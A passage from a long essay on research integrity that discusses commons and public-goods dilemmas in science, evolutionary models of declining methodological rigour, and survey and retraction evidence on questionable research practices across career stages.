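Readers' attention is rival too, though readers can protect it by ignoring most of what appears. Herzog (2026), in *Academic publishing as a public good*, argues that academics cannot simply post everything online, because readers need help deciding what to read. Journals provide some of that help by being selective, but those that charge authors per article earn more by publishing more. When readers can't keep up, they miss papers they would have wanted to read, and the researchers who wrote them lose an audience. An unknown early-career researcher probably loses more than a famous professor does. Someone can still find a neglected paper years later, but by then its author may have left research. Herzog speculates that small fields with clear boundaries suffer less from this problem.

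The average reliability of papers is different because using papers doesn't reduce it. Authors lower it by adding unreliable work, so the harm is more like pollution than grazing. Suppose that 90 of a field's 100 papers are sound, and that researchers then add 50 more, of which only 25 are sound. The share of sound papers falls from 90% to 77%, even though their number rises from 90 to 115. Readers who can tell good papers from bad ones are better off, but a doctoral student who can't, and who picks at random, is more than twice as likely to build on a bad one and may lose a year to an effect that does not exist. Others can repair individual papers through replication, correction or retraction, but this takes much longer than making the error did and does not automatically fix later work that relied on those papers.

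Fabricated references are a visible form of damage to the scientific literature. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million papers in the biomedical database PubMed. The audit found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. Readers can catch a fabricated reference by looking it up, but an error in a statistical analysis is much harder to find. The audit did not measure how often the papers' conclusions were wrong.

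Researchers also share an ability to judge papers quickly from quality signals, which are visible features, such as polished prose, that help a reader guess how sound a paper is. A signal is useful only as long as sound papers show it more often than unsound ones. Readers can rely on a signal without weakening it, but authors weaken it whenever they produce the feature without the care that used to go with it. Castellacci and colleagues report evidence that this has already happened to complex language, which used to go with higher assessed quality but has gone with lower quality since researchers adopted language models. When a signal weakens, careful authors have a harder time showing that their work is careful, and hiring committees learn less from a publication list. If readers respond by trusting only well-known names and universities, this will mainly hurt newcomers. Restraint by a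 few authors won't restore a signal that anyone can easily imitate, so readers would have to find one that is harder to fake, such as data and code they can check.

Castellacci and colleagues count research capacity among the things also at risk. A doctoral student who has a model do her analysis may publish sooner but never learn to do it herself. This harms her first, and later the field if she has to supervise or review other people's analyses. Retraining is possible but hard to fit into a short contract.

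### The commons in Everett and Earp's title

Everett and Earp cite Hardin and illustrate defection with the example of someone who uses all the available resources for her own advantage. Their psychologist, however, contributes to the crisis "by omission" when she doesn't repeat other people's studies. A published replication is a public good, because everyone in the field can learn from it and reading it doesn't use it up. Their argument is therefore about the undersupply of replications, although their title refers to the overuse of a shared resource.

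Others make the same slip. Frischmann and colleagues complain that "tragedy of the commons" has become a catchphrase for free riding in general. The National Research Council's *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) lists commons dilemmas and public goods tasks as separate kinds of social dilemma. Since both can meet Dawes's conditions, confusing them does not undermine Everett and Earp's claim that psychologists face a dilemma.

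The difference between overuse and undersupply matters when choosing a solution. *Diagnosing Social Dilemmas* makes the general point that different incentive structures may need different remedies. Overuse calls for limits, such as a cap on submissions or a fee, while undersupply calls for getting someone to do the missing work, whether through pay from an employer, a university requirement or rewards from colleagues. If every psychologist could submit only two papers a year, reviewers would have more time, but nobody would have a new reason to run a replication. Some might have less reason, since a replication would use up one of their two submissions.

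Everett and Earp propose a compulsory replication during the doctorate, which would increase the supply of replications and so suits the problem they describe. But it would also draw on a commons, the kind of resource their title mentions, because students would have to make a good-faith effort to publish their replications and journals would need reviewers for them. If a thousand students a year each submitted one paper, and each paper went to three reviewers, the field would need 3,000 more reports a year, even before any rejected paper went to a second journal. The replications may well be worth the extra reviewing.

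The two problems also differ in how much one person can achieve alone. A psychologist who runs a good replication gives the field something useful, whatever her colleagues do. But if she holds back a minor paper to spare the reviewers, another author's submission may take up the time she saved them. Voluntary restraint therefore does little to reduce overuse unless others hold back too.

People also behave differently in laboratory versions of the two problems. Ostrom notes that players in repeated public goods experiments at first contribute more than theory predicts, then drift down towards the prediction, while players in commons experiments at first do worse than predicted and slowly improve. The two kinds of experiment also use different payoffs, so the difference between giving and taking may not be the only cause of this contrast. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that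 results from one kind apply to the other.

Many real resources pose both problems at once. Farmers have to limit how much water they take and also maintain the canals. Peer review is similar, and Farooq and Iqbal complain that researchers submit as much as they can while putting as little effort as possible into reviewing. One principle Ostrom associates with long-lived institutions is that users should contribute in proportion to how much they benefit. Applied to journals, this would suggest that people who submit more should review more.

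### Three papers and the harm they do

A weak paper that nobody reads misleads no one and doesn't change the average reliability of the papers people use. If the author posted it as a preprint, it didn't take up referees' time either. Its main effect may be on the job market, where it lengthens the author's publication list and makes her rivals' lists look shorter. In that case, the sensible remedy lies with hiring committees that count papers without reading them. But the paper could still do harm if a literature search turns it up later. Even if nobody ever reads it, it could affect the next generation of AI models, since Castellacci and colleagues warn that papers written with AI can become training data.

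A false result does more damage when it enters a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies to get a better estimate than any one of them provides. Suppose four sound studies find that a training course raises test scores by 1 point, and a fifth study of the same size wrongly reports 6 points. If the meta-analysis weights them equally, the pooled estimate is (4 × 1 + 6) ÷ 5 = 2 points, twice the true effect. Teachers and other researchers may rely on that figure without reading the fifth study.

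Here the harm grows with the number of people who use the result, but they are not overusing anything. A limit on submissions would help only if it happened to exclude the faulty study. The field lacked a check, either by the study's author or by someone who repeated it. Finding the error may take years. Removing the study and recalculating the average then takes minutes, but papers that have already cited the 2-point estimate will usually not be corrected.

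The third paper is sound but trivial. Its author did all the checking its claims need, and every claim is true, so it slightly raises the average reliability of the record. It also takes three reviewers five hours each. If two journals reject it and a third accepts it, each using new reviewers, it takes up 45 hours that could have gone to papers whose errors mattered more. The author took no shortcut, yet she still used a lot of the reviewing time that researchers share. Careful work protects the record from false results, but it can still leave reviewers with too much to read.

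A fee or a cap could discourage papers like this one. But editors and reviewers often disagree about what is trivial, and psychologists have long treated replications as trivial. Farooq and Iqbal propose that each submission require credits that authors earn by reviewing. This requirement would make trivial papers harder to submit, but unless the journal exempted replications, it would also make them harder to submit, and Everett and Earp want more of them.

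## How shortcuts can spread without anyone choosing them

The researchers in the ten-person game take the shortcut because they know what it would bring them. But weak methods can also spread through a field when nobody calculates like this. Suppose a psychologist learned from her adviser to test 20 people per group. She believes this is enough, and she publishes often because small studies are quick. She gets a permanent post and trains six doctoral students, who also learn to test 20. A colleague who learned to test 200 publishes less, fails to find a post and trains nobody. The field's typical study gets smaller, although neither psychologist changed her methods or did anything she thought was wrong.

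Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino (2022), in *The Cultural Evolution of Science*, distinguish two ways incentives can change a field. The first is choice, where researchers adjust their practices to win jobs, grants and recognition. The second is selection, where successful researchers pass their practices on to more people than others do, through their students or through colleagues who imitate them. Selection requires that methods differ between researchers, that these differences affect who succeeds, and that newcomers learn their methods from successful researchers.

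When shortcuts spread through selection, caring about the truth is less likely to keep researchers from taking them, because researchers may not realize they are shortcuts. For example, a psychologist may study only 20 people because she believes that is enough.

### Why small studies persisted

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built an influential model of selection, partly to explain why low statistical power had persisted for so long. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that most psychology studies had too little power. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this showed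 no sign of improving over the period.

Choice could explain this, since a researcher with a limited budget may get more papers out of several small studies than out of one large one. Selection could also explain it. Smaldino and McElreath observe that researchers' common misunderstandings of statistics nearly all make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that would hurt a career are much rarer. One would expect this if people with the harmful kind tend not to get jobs, although people may also be slow to notice errors that benefit them. They suspect that both processes are at work, and they built the model to find out whether selection alone could cause the damage.

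### One hundred honest labs

The model contains 100 labs, which test new hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. No lab cheats, and no lab ever changes its methods. Labs differ in three traits:

- The detection rate, W, is the chance that a lab recognises a true hypothesis as true. Smaldino and McElreath call this "power", but it covers everything from the design of a study to the interpretation of its results, so a lab with small samples can still have a high detection rate.
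- Effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for the rigour of the lab's methods.
- The replication rate is the share of a lab's studies that repeat a published finding.

Effort makes a lab slower to start new studies. In each time step, a lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e), where e is its effort. But effort also reduces false positives, which are false hypotheses that the lab accepts as true. The false-positive rate is W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e), where W is the lab's chance of detecting a true effect. Any lab could detect every true effect by accepting every hypothesis, so the formula assumes that it takes effort to find most of the true effects without also accepting many false ones. Journals in the model publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

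The labs start with a detection rate of 80% and an effort of 75. The formulas show how much a lab that does no replications would publish at that effort and at two lower levels.

| Effort | Chance of starting a study in each step | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

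Even the careful lab publishes many false results, because most of the hypotheses it tests are false and its negative results go unpublished. The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as many papers. It also publishes slightly more true results, about 8 per 100 steps versus 5, because it works faster and is just as likely to detect a true effect. The harm is that readers cannot tell which 8 of its 68 papers to trust.

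After each time step, one lab closes and another opens. The simulation draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then makes a new random draw of ten, and the lab with the most credit from publications becomes the parent of the new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's traits, with an occasional small random change. This represents a successful professor whose students start their own labs and work much as she taught them.

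Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of the simulation 50 times, for a million steps each time. They first left out replication, held effort constant and let the detection rate change from parent to offspring. The detection rate rose to 100% and the false-positive rate rose with it, until every lab accepted every hypothesis. They acknowledge that no real lab could get away with this. They then fixed the detection rate at 80%, as if universities or journals enforced it, and let effort change instead. Labs that put in slightly less effort published slightly more and so had more offspring. Effort fell to its minimum, the level in the bottom row of the table.

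Smaldino and McElreath expect the same result whenever negative results are harder to publish or lower effort lets a lab produce more. At least one of these conditions probably holds in most fields. But they did not test the full range of possible settings, and the model gives little indication of how quickly a real field would change. Since one lab in 100 closes at each step, a million steps amount to about 10,000 lab lifetimes. A real field would need larger differences between labs, or faster copying, to change noticeably within a few decades. They point out that the decline would speed up if researchers also imitated successful colleagues.

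The model is also an imperfect fit for the evidence that motivated it. The reviews found low statistical power, whereas labs in the model detect at least 80% of true effects. Both can be true if researchers with small samples try several analyses until one finds an effect. The model therefore seems to describe flexible analysis better than it describes small samples.

Smaldino and McElreath describe good science as a public good, but they doubt that the usual ways of sustaining cooperation, such as reciprocity and punishment, would be enough. In the ten-researcher game, each player's points included her share of a sound research record, whereas in the selection model only credit for publications determines which labs have offspring. A field of careful labs would know more, but that would not help a careful lab outcompete a careless one.

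### What replication does in the model

Everett and Earp hoped that more replications would make psychology more reliable. Smaldino and McElreath tested a similar idea under conditions that strongly favoured it. In their test, journals published every replication, whatever its result, and a replication earned half as much credit as a new finding. The original lab gained a tenth of a paper's credit if another lab confirmed its finding, and lost 100 times the paper's credit if the replication failed.

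Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. This happened because the simulation picks the lab with the most points as the parent, however badly similar labs have done on average. Suppose that five careful labs have earned 8 points each. Five careless labs have earned 20 points each, but other researchers have caught four of them in an error, which cost each of the four 100 points. The careless labs now average −60 points, but the one that nobody caught still has 20, the highest score of all ten labs, so it becomes the parent.

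Smaldino and McElreath compared labs at effort levels of 75 and 15. With enough replication, the careful labs could do better on average, but the highest scores still went to careless ones. The result about replication may therefore depend on how strongly a field rewards its top scorers. The decline of effort seems less sensitive to those rewards. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) note in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* that a later study made each lab's chance of reproducing proportional to its payoff and got qualitatively the same results.

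Kohrt and colleagues also found an error in the original model. Before Smaldino and McElreath joined the project, Kohrt rebuilt the model in another programming language from its published description. The new version reproduced four of the five simulation figures. It did not reproduce the fifth, in which both effort and the replication rate could change, because the original code made every lab replicate 1% of the time, whatever its own rate was meant to be. The labs' intended rates had still risen from 1% to about 8% in the original, because random changes could push them a long way up but never below zero. Smaldino and McElreath had attributed this rise to weak selection in favour of replication.

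In the corrected model, the replication rate climbs to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then falls again. It rises at first because a replication always earns half a point, while a new study at the initial level of effort has only a 12.5% chance of producing a publishable result, worth one point. If we ignore the penalties for failed replications, new studies earn more on average only when they come out positive more than half the time, which happens once effort drops below about 4.

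Effort drops that far because labs earn the same credit for a careless replication as for a careful one. At an effort of 4, a lab would "confirm" a false finding 44% of the time, compared with 5% at the start. Labs can therefore replicate far more often while their replications become nearly worthless as checks. Anyone who wants to reward replications, as Everett and Earp do, has to consider how carefully labs will do them.

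Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the error in *Correction to: "The natural selection of bad science"* (2023). Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught it, but they conclude that the original argument holds because effort still collapses eventually.

### Small studies as the best career choice

Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, reach a similarly bleak result without selection. They work out what a researcher should do to have the most successful career. She has a fixed budget for collecting data and decides how much of it to spend on new ideas rather than on confirming earlier findings, and how many people to include in each study of a new idea. Journals publish these exploratory studies only if the result is statistically significant. Confirmatory studies are large,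 and journals may accept them even when their results are not significant.

In one version of the model, the value of her publications to her career is

V = γN + 1 − e^(−φ(N + C))

where N is the number of exploratory papers, C is the number of confirmatory papers and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The number γ is a bonus for novelty, and φ determines how quickly additional papers lose their value. Higginson and Munafò think that current hiring and assessment correspond to high values of both, such as γ = 0.09 and φ = 0.9. With these values, a first confirmatory paper is worth 0.59 but a fourth paper of this kind adds only 0.04. A fourth paper adds 0.13 if it is exploratory, about three times as much.

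A researcher's best strategy for her career is to spend most of her budget on exploratory studies with a statistical power of only 10% to 40%. About half of the conclusions she publishes will then be wrong. Small studies are attractive because a test of a nonexistent effect has a 5% chance of a significant result however few people take part, and the false positive counts towards her career like any other finding. Suppose that one hypothesis in five is true. If she runs 100 studies with a power of 15%, she can expect 3 true positives and 4 false ones. With a power of 80%, she could expect 16 true positives and still 4 false ones, but her budget would cover far fewer studies. Higginson and Munafò calculate that if false positives did not count towards her career, the best sample size would be four times as large.

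Higginson and Munafò's model identifies the strategy that brings researchers the most career success, but it doesn't show how they arrive at it. Higginson and Munafò say that researchers may adapt "consciously or unconsciously", and they borrow their method from biology, where either an animal's decisions or natural selection can lead to the best strategy. Wu and colleagues reasonably classify this as a model of choice, but a field full of small exploratory studies is compatible with both choice and selection.

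### Racing to be first

Researchers also compete to publish discoveries first. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan model this competition as a process of selection in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021). In their model, each new generation of scientists tends to copy the sample sizes used by successful scientists. Larger samples give more statistical power but take longer to collect, so a rival is more likely to publish first. When rewards go mainly to whoever publishes first, sample sizes shrink over the generations and research becomes less reliable.

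Suppose two scientists are looking for the same small effect, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. One tests 50 people per group, which gives her a 17% chance of detecting it. The other tests 150 per group and has a 41% chance. The first scientist can finish three studies in the time the second needs for one, so her chance of at least one success in that time is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. She also has a 31% chance of succeeding before her rival has any result.

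Now suppose that every study needs preparation that takes as long as collecting data from 150 people per group. While the first scientist runs three studies, the second can run two, which gives her a 65% chance (1 − 0.59²) of at least one success. Preparation takes up more of the first scientist's time because she has to repeat it more often. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan likewise find that longer preparation leads to larger samples. Giving more credit to scientists who publish second also helps, because it makes a slow and careful study less risky.

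Tiokhin and colleagues also found that large rewards for negative results make samples smaller. This is surprising, because the bias against negative results helps drive effort down in Smaldino and McElreath's model. In a blog post about the paper, *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, Tiokhin explains that a publication in their model earns the same reward whatever the study's statistical power. A tiny study that finds nothing, perhaps because it was too small to find anything, can then be an easy way to get a paper. Rewards for negative results could still be useful if journals also checked that the studies were large enough.

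One reviewer complained that the model's main results were "a bit inevitable given the assumptions". That is partly right, and it would apply to most models of this kind. If careless work produces more papers, and more papers lead to more successors, careless work will spread. The models are more informative when a plausible change to an assumption changes the outcome.

### When effort leads to better hypotheses

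Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, made such a change. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, labs draw their hypotheses as if from a bag, and a careful lab is no more likely to draw a true one than a careless lab. Stewart and Plotkin assume instead that effort also improves a lab's hypotheses. A lab that reads widely or works out the theory behind its experiments is more likely to test something true. The probability that its hypothesis is true is

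(b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) ÷ e

where b₀ is the probability at the lowest level of effort and b₁ is the limit it approaches as effort increases. In their main example, b₀ is 1% and b₁ is 25%.

Stewart and Plotkin compared three situations. Effort collapsed, as before, when every lab had only weak hypotheses, 1% of which were true. It also collapsed when every lab had strong hypotheses, 25% of which were true, without having to work for them. But when labs could raise the share of true hypotheses from 1% towards 25% by working harder, effort increased and false positives became rare. Effort still collapsed in the first two situations when Stewart and Plotkin changed the formulas for true and false positives. Whether effort collapses in the model therefore depends on whether labs have to work to find good hypotheses.

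This assumption matters because labs want positive results, and true hypotheses produce them even when a lab tests carefully. Consider a lab that recognises every true hypothesis, cannot get its false-positive rate below 4% and is slowed by effort as much as labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model. At an effort of 7, about 22% of its hypotheses are true, and Stewart and Plotkin's formulas imply that it publishes about 21 papers per 100 time steps. If its effort drops to 2, it works faster and its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 8%, but only 13% of its hypotheses are true, so it publishes about 19 papers. Raising its effort far above 7 would also reduce its output, because each study would take too long.

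But a lab at the minimum effort of 1 accepts every hypothesis and publishes 100 papers in the same time. Careful science survives in the model because a slightly less careful lab publishes less, and because new labs differ only slightly from their parents. A lab that jumped from careful work to accepting everything would beat all the others. Stewart and Plotkin emphasise that the careless state is always stable too, so whether a field ends up careful or careless depends partly on where it starts, as in a coordination game.

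With the main example's hypotheses and no replication, the careful state was stable only if labs could get their false-positive rate down to about 8% or less. With better theory, it was stable at higher rates too. Replication could also help. In one comparison, effort collapsed when labs did no replications but rose when one study in ten was a replication. In some calculations, however, high levels of replication pulled a field back to the careless state.

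Stewart and Plotkin's model also assumes that a single trait, effort, controls both how well a lab chooses its hypotheses and how rigorously it tests them. Real labs can separate the two. A psychologist might spend months on theory and then try several analyses until one supports her prediction. Stewart and Plotkin say that the only direct benefit of effort in their model is better hypotheses. If labs could save effort on testing alone, selection would therefore presumably favour those that did. Their result is most convincing for fields where developing a theory also forces researchers to test it properly, for example because the theory makes exact numerical predictions that are hard to match by luck.

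The second of their three situations may also be relevant to generative AI. If every lab could get equally promising hypotheses from a model without effort, labs would no longer benefit from working hard to choose them. A larger share of published results would be true than if every lab had weak hypotheses, but labs would have no more reason to test their hypotheses carefully.

### How to tell selection from choice

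Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these models have led to relatively little new empirical work. Part of the difficulty is that choice and selection can produce the same trend. Suppose that half of a field's labs test 100 people per study and the other half test 40, for an average of 70. Ten years later, the average is 52. Every lab may have chosen to cut its samples by about a quarter, or selection may have raised the share of small-sample labs from 50% to 80% while every lab kept its sample size. Telling these explanations apart requires tracking the same labs over time, including labs that close.

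Imitation is hard to classify as either choice or selection. A researcher who copies a famous colleague's methods has changed her own practice, but Wu and colleagues count this as selection because the colleague's success spreads the method. It would help to know whether researchers respond directly to a new rule or wait to see who prospers under it. If researchers choose their methods in response to the rules, existing staff at a university that stopped counting papers should change their methods within a few years. Under pure selection, little should change until new people replace them.

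Some evidence shows that individual researchers respond to incentives. Tripodi and colleagues, for example, found that output rose before tenure within the same researchers' careers. But output does not measure how well they checked their work.

An experiment gives clearer evidence that competition can reduce checking. Tiokhin and Derex, in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (2019), had 260 students guess which of two colours was more common in a grid of 25 hidden tiles. They could uncover as many tiles as they liked, but this took time. Some were racing a rival and earned nothing if the rival had already guessed correctly. These students uncovered about four fewer tiles per grid than those without a rival and were about 7 percentage points less likely to be right. Selection cannot explain the difference, because no student had inherited a method from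 a successful predecessor. However, students in a short game may behave differently from scientists who have to live with their mistakes.

Hill and Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), they found that scientists in the most competitive races deposited their protein structures two months sooner than scientists working on lower-priority proteins, and that the structures from these races were of significantly lower quality. Labs may be choosing to rush some proteins and take their time over others, or the competitive proteins may attract labs that are already hasty, possibly because selection favoured such labs.

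The evidence for selection is more fragmentary. Smaldino and McElreath cite figures showing that newly hired evolutionary biologists at the French research agency CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Such employers may be selecting strongly for output, but we can't tell from the figures whether the most productive candidates used weaker methods. Higginson and Munafò cite a survey in which early-career researchers were more likely to report questionable behaviour if their mentors had taught them how to survive in the profession. This looks like a practice passing from one generation to the next, but the mentors may have been teaching their students to respond to incentives, in which case the students would be choosing the behaviour.

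A better test would compare students with their advisers. If methods are inherited, students from small-sample labs should keep running small studies after they move to a department that rewards large ones. If researchers mainly choose their methods, the students should soon work like their new colleagues. The test would also need data on how people who left academia had worked, since selection works largely through who leaves. They are hard to study because a doctoral student who spent four years on one careful experiment, found nothing and left may not have published any papers.

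## Does publication pressure cause shortcuts early in a career?

People who left academia are hard to study, but there is plenty of evidence on those who stayed. Based on Everett and Earp's argument, we should look for evidence that early-career researchers take more shortcuts than their seniors and that publication pressure is the reason. Either could be true without the other. Doctoral students might take more shortcuts because nobody has taught them better, or pressure might affect researchers of every rank equally.

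The social dilemma can exist even if early-career researchers behave no worse than senior ones. In the ten-researcher game, a professor may take the same shortcut as a postdoc despite a smaller private gain. Equal rates of shortcuts at every rank would only count against the narrower idea that a secure job protects people from temptation. Most of the evidence concerns questionable research practices and fraud, not the decision to skip a replication, so it is only indirect evidence about Everett and Earp's example.

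### What researchers admit to

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports results from the Dutch national survey on research integrity, one of the largest of its kind. Researchers at all 22 Dutch universities and university medical centres were invited, and 6,813 completed it. They rated how often they had engaged in 11 questionable practices over the previous three years, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Just over half (51.3%) gave at least one practice a score of 5 or more, which Gopalakrishna and colleagues count as frequent. The most common were failing to submit sound negative studies for publication (17.5%) and saying too little about a study's flaws (17.0%). But the list also includes poor note-taking and insufficient supervision of junior colleagues, so the 51.3% does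 not mean that half of Dutch researchers regularly distort their findings.

Researchers who felt more publication pressure were more likely to admit to frequently engaging in at least one questionable research practice. An increase of one standard deviation in pressure, about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, was associated with 1.22 times the odds of doing so. In a group where 51.3% frequently engage in at least one practice, this would mean a rise to about 56%. The association remained after adjustment for field, rank, gender, mentoring, competition and several other factors. Gopalakrishna and colleagues found no clear link between pressure and fabricating or falsifying data, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

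The differences between ranks were small. The share who frequently engaged in at least one practice was 52.5% among doctoral candidates and junior researchers, 52.3% among postdocs and assistant professors, and 48.9% among associate and full professors. After adjustment, the doctoral group had 1.16 times the odds of the postdoc group, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.32, so the true difference could be close to zero.

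The gap was clearer for some individual practices. In the doctoral group, 20.0% frequently cited sources selectively to support their own findings or beliefs, compared with 13.5% of postdocs and assistant professors and 9.5% of senior professors. But doctoral candidates were no more likely than postdocs to withhold negative results. They also answered more often that a practice did not apply to them, which left fewer practices that could qualify them as frequent offenders.

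Pressure does not explain this pattern well. Postdocs and assistant professors averaged 4.2 on the pressure scale and doctoral candidates 3.8, yet the doctoral group had slightly higher odds of a frequent questionable practice. This is a weak test because the difference in pressure is small. Even if the association with pressure were entirely causal, that difference would raise the postdoc group's rate by less than 2 percentage points. The figure of 1.16 is stronger evidence because it already takes pressure into account, so the pressure scale does not capture whatever sets doctoral candidates apart.

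The survey's categories also obscure the most important comparison for job security, because they group postdocs, who are early-career researchers, with assistant professors, some of whom have permanent posts.

Brooker (2026), in *Why researchers cut corners*, found a steeper decline over the career. The survey, from late 2024, covers 3,050 researchers, mostly in Europe, who reported their own career stage. Each standard deviation increase in pressure was associated with 1.24 times the odds, almost the same as the Dutch estimate. The surveys used different lists of practices and pressure scales, so the table is useful only for comparing career stages within each survey.

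| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch survey: frequently engaged in at least one practice | 52.5% | 52.3% | 48.9% |
| Dutch survey: average pressure score | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Brooker's survey: frequently engaged in at least one practice | 36.9% | 31.1% | 22.2% |
| Brooker's survey: average pressure score | 4.64 | 4.44 | 4.16 |

In Brooker's data, pressure and questionable practices both decline with seniority, as Everett and Earp would expect. After adjustment, the difference in frequent questionable practices between early-career and mid-career researchers was no longer statistically significant, but late-career researchers still had clearly lower odds of frequent questionable practices than mid-career researchers.

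Two other results fit less well. Among retired researchers, 21.8% reported a frequent questionable practice, almost the same share as in late career, although they felt less pressure and presumably had no job to win. Questionable practices were also directly associated with a wish for fame and esteem, but not clearly with a wish for career growth. Brooker found a small indirect association with career growth, because people who wanted it also cared more about publishing often and being cited, and those who cared more about this reported more questionable practices.

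In Portugal, many researchers spend years or even decades in junior, temporary posts, so age and rank are easier to separate. Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa (2026), in *The 'shades of grey' in research integrity*, surveyed 1,573 researchers at Portuguese universities. Younger researchers admitted to a somewhat larger number of questionable practices, but seniority made no significant difference. If insecure jobs were the main cause, one might have expected seniority to matter and age not to. But the survey did not cover contracts, and its "junior" category combined doctoral students with assistant professors.

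Researchers who had published more also admitted to more questionable practices. Pressure could explain this, but so could opportunity. One of the most common admissions was naming co-authors who had not contributed enough, and someone who writes 20 papers has more chances to do that than someone who writes five.

Whether junior or senior researchers admit to more questionable practices varies between countries. *Researchers on research integrity* describes a survey of 45,000 researchers in Europe and 2,300 in the United States. According to Entradas and colleagues, junior researchers in that survey admitted to more questionable practices than senior ones in Europe, but to fewer in the United States. Pressure alone does not easily explain the American result, since assistant professors there face an up-or-out tenure decision. Brooker recruited from the same survey's respondents, so the two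 European results are not independent. It seems fair to say that early-career researchers in Europe admit to slightly more questionable practices than senior ones, but not that this is true of early-career researchers in general.

### Retracted papers and duplicated images

Retractions provide evidence of misconduct that does not depend on researchers admitting it. A journal retracts a paper to tell readers not to rely on it, usually because of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. In *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage, Not Gender or Pressures*, Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015) compared 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011 with 1,181 other papers from the same journals and issues. Authors with a shorter publication history were more likely to have written a retracted paper.

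They found no such pattern among 2,226 papers with published corrections, which usually concern honest mistakes. If inexperience made people careless in general, we might also expect more corrections early in a career. But authors often decide whether to correct a paper, so the lack of a difference is only weak evidence against inexperience as the cause.

Fanelli and colleagues found little support for pressure as the cause. Authors who published a lot, or in high-impact journals, were less likely to have a retraction. The risk was no higher, and in some analyses lower, in countries where publications decide individual careers or the funding of institutions. It was higher in China, South Korea and Turkey, which paid researchers cash for publications, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses, the one that looked at last authors rather than first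 authors.

However, a long publication list probably doesn't indicate high pressure. A postdoc with 20 papers probably worries less about the next one than a postdoc with two. In Higginson and Munafò's model, each additional paper adds less to a career than the one before, so the temptation to take shortcuts should be greatest for people who have published little.

The comparison between countries is also hard to interpret. The United States ties careers to publications, but it has legally enforced misconduct policies and an academic culture that encourages criticism, and Fanelli and colleagues expected both to reduce misconduct. China and South Korea paid cash for publications, but they share a more hierarchical academic culture, which was expected to increase the risk of misconduct. The study has too few countries in each group to separate the effects of publication incentives from those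 of policy and culture.

A later study, *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis* (Fanelli, Costas and colleagues, 2018), did not depend on someone complaining and an editor acting, as retractions do. It used 8,138 papers from the journal *PLoS ONE* that three of the researchers had already checked by eye for duplicated images, finding problems in 346. In 83 of these, the same image appeared twice, possibly because someone had mislabelled it. In the other 263, someone had shifted, rotated or altered the image, which is harder to do by accident.

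For those 263 papers, the results resembled those for retractions. Early-career authors and authors from countries with cash rewards had a higher risk, while other national incentives to publish were associated with no extra risk or a lower risk. One sentence in the results gives the opposite direction for early-career authors, but this is probably a slip, because the finding is presented there as agreeing with the predicted higher risk. In an additional analysis of richer countries, first authors who published a lot also had a higher risk. Fanelli and colleagues note that this could be the first direct support for the pressure hypothesis in such data, or a false positive from running many analyses.

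The two studies share two authors and use similar methods, so a replication by another team would be useful. Far more data is now available for one, since *Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) uses a database of more than 62,000 retracted articles. A larger sample would still need careful matching. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) followed about 10.5 million biomedical papers, of which journals retracted 0.041% between February 2024 and October 2026. Papers that cited an already retracted paper were 8.8 times as likely to be retracted in that period. Within the same journal and year, the odds were only about three times as high, because retractions cluster in particular journals.

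A few authors also account for many retractions. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) reports that 10.5% of authors with a retracted paper had two or more, and 13 people had at least 50. A simple count of retractions could therefore reflect a few people's records more than differences between career stages. To address this, the 2015 study included only one paper from each author.

### Why the methods can disagree

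Results from the surveys and the retraction studies partly differ because they measure different behaviour. Gopalakrishna and colleagues linked pressure to questionable practices but not to fabrication, and most retractions involve fraud or plagiarism. A postdoc under pressure might not mention a weakness in her study, even if she would never consider making up data. If so, pressure could make the research record less reliable while hardly affecting the number of retractions.

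Surveys also depend on honesty. Suppose half of junior and half of senior researchers take shortcuts, but 90% of those juniors admit it, compared with 80% of those seniors. In a survey, 45% of juniors and 40% of seniors would then report shortcuts. This gap is larger than the one between doctoral candidates and senior professors in the Dutch survey.

There is some reason to suspect such a difference. Haven, Tijdink and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining variance in perceived research misbehavior*, asked 1,298 researchers in Amsterdam what misbehaviour they had seen in others. Senior researchers reported more than doctoral students did, and Haven and colleagues suggest that juniors may be more honest about themselves. Another possibility is that professors see more of other people's work because they review and supervise more of it.

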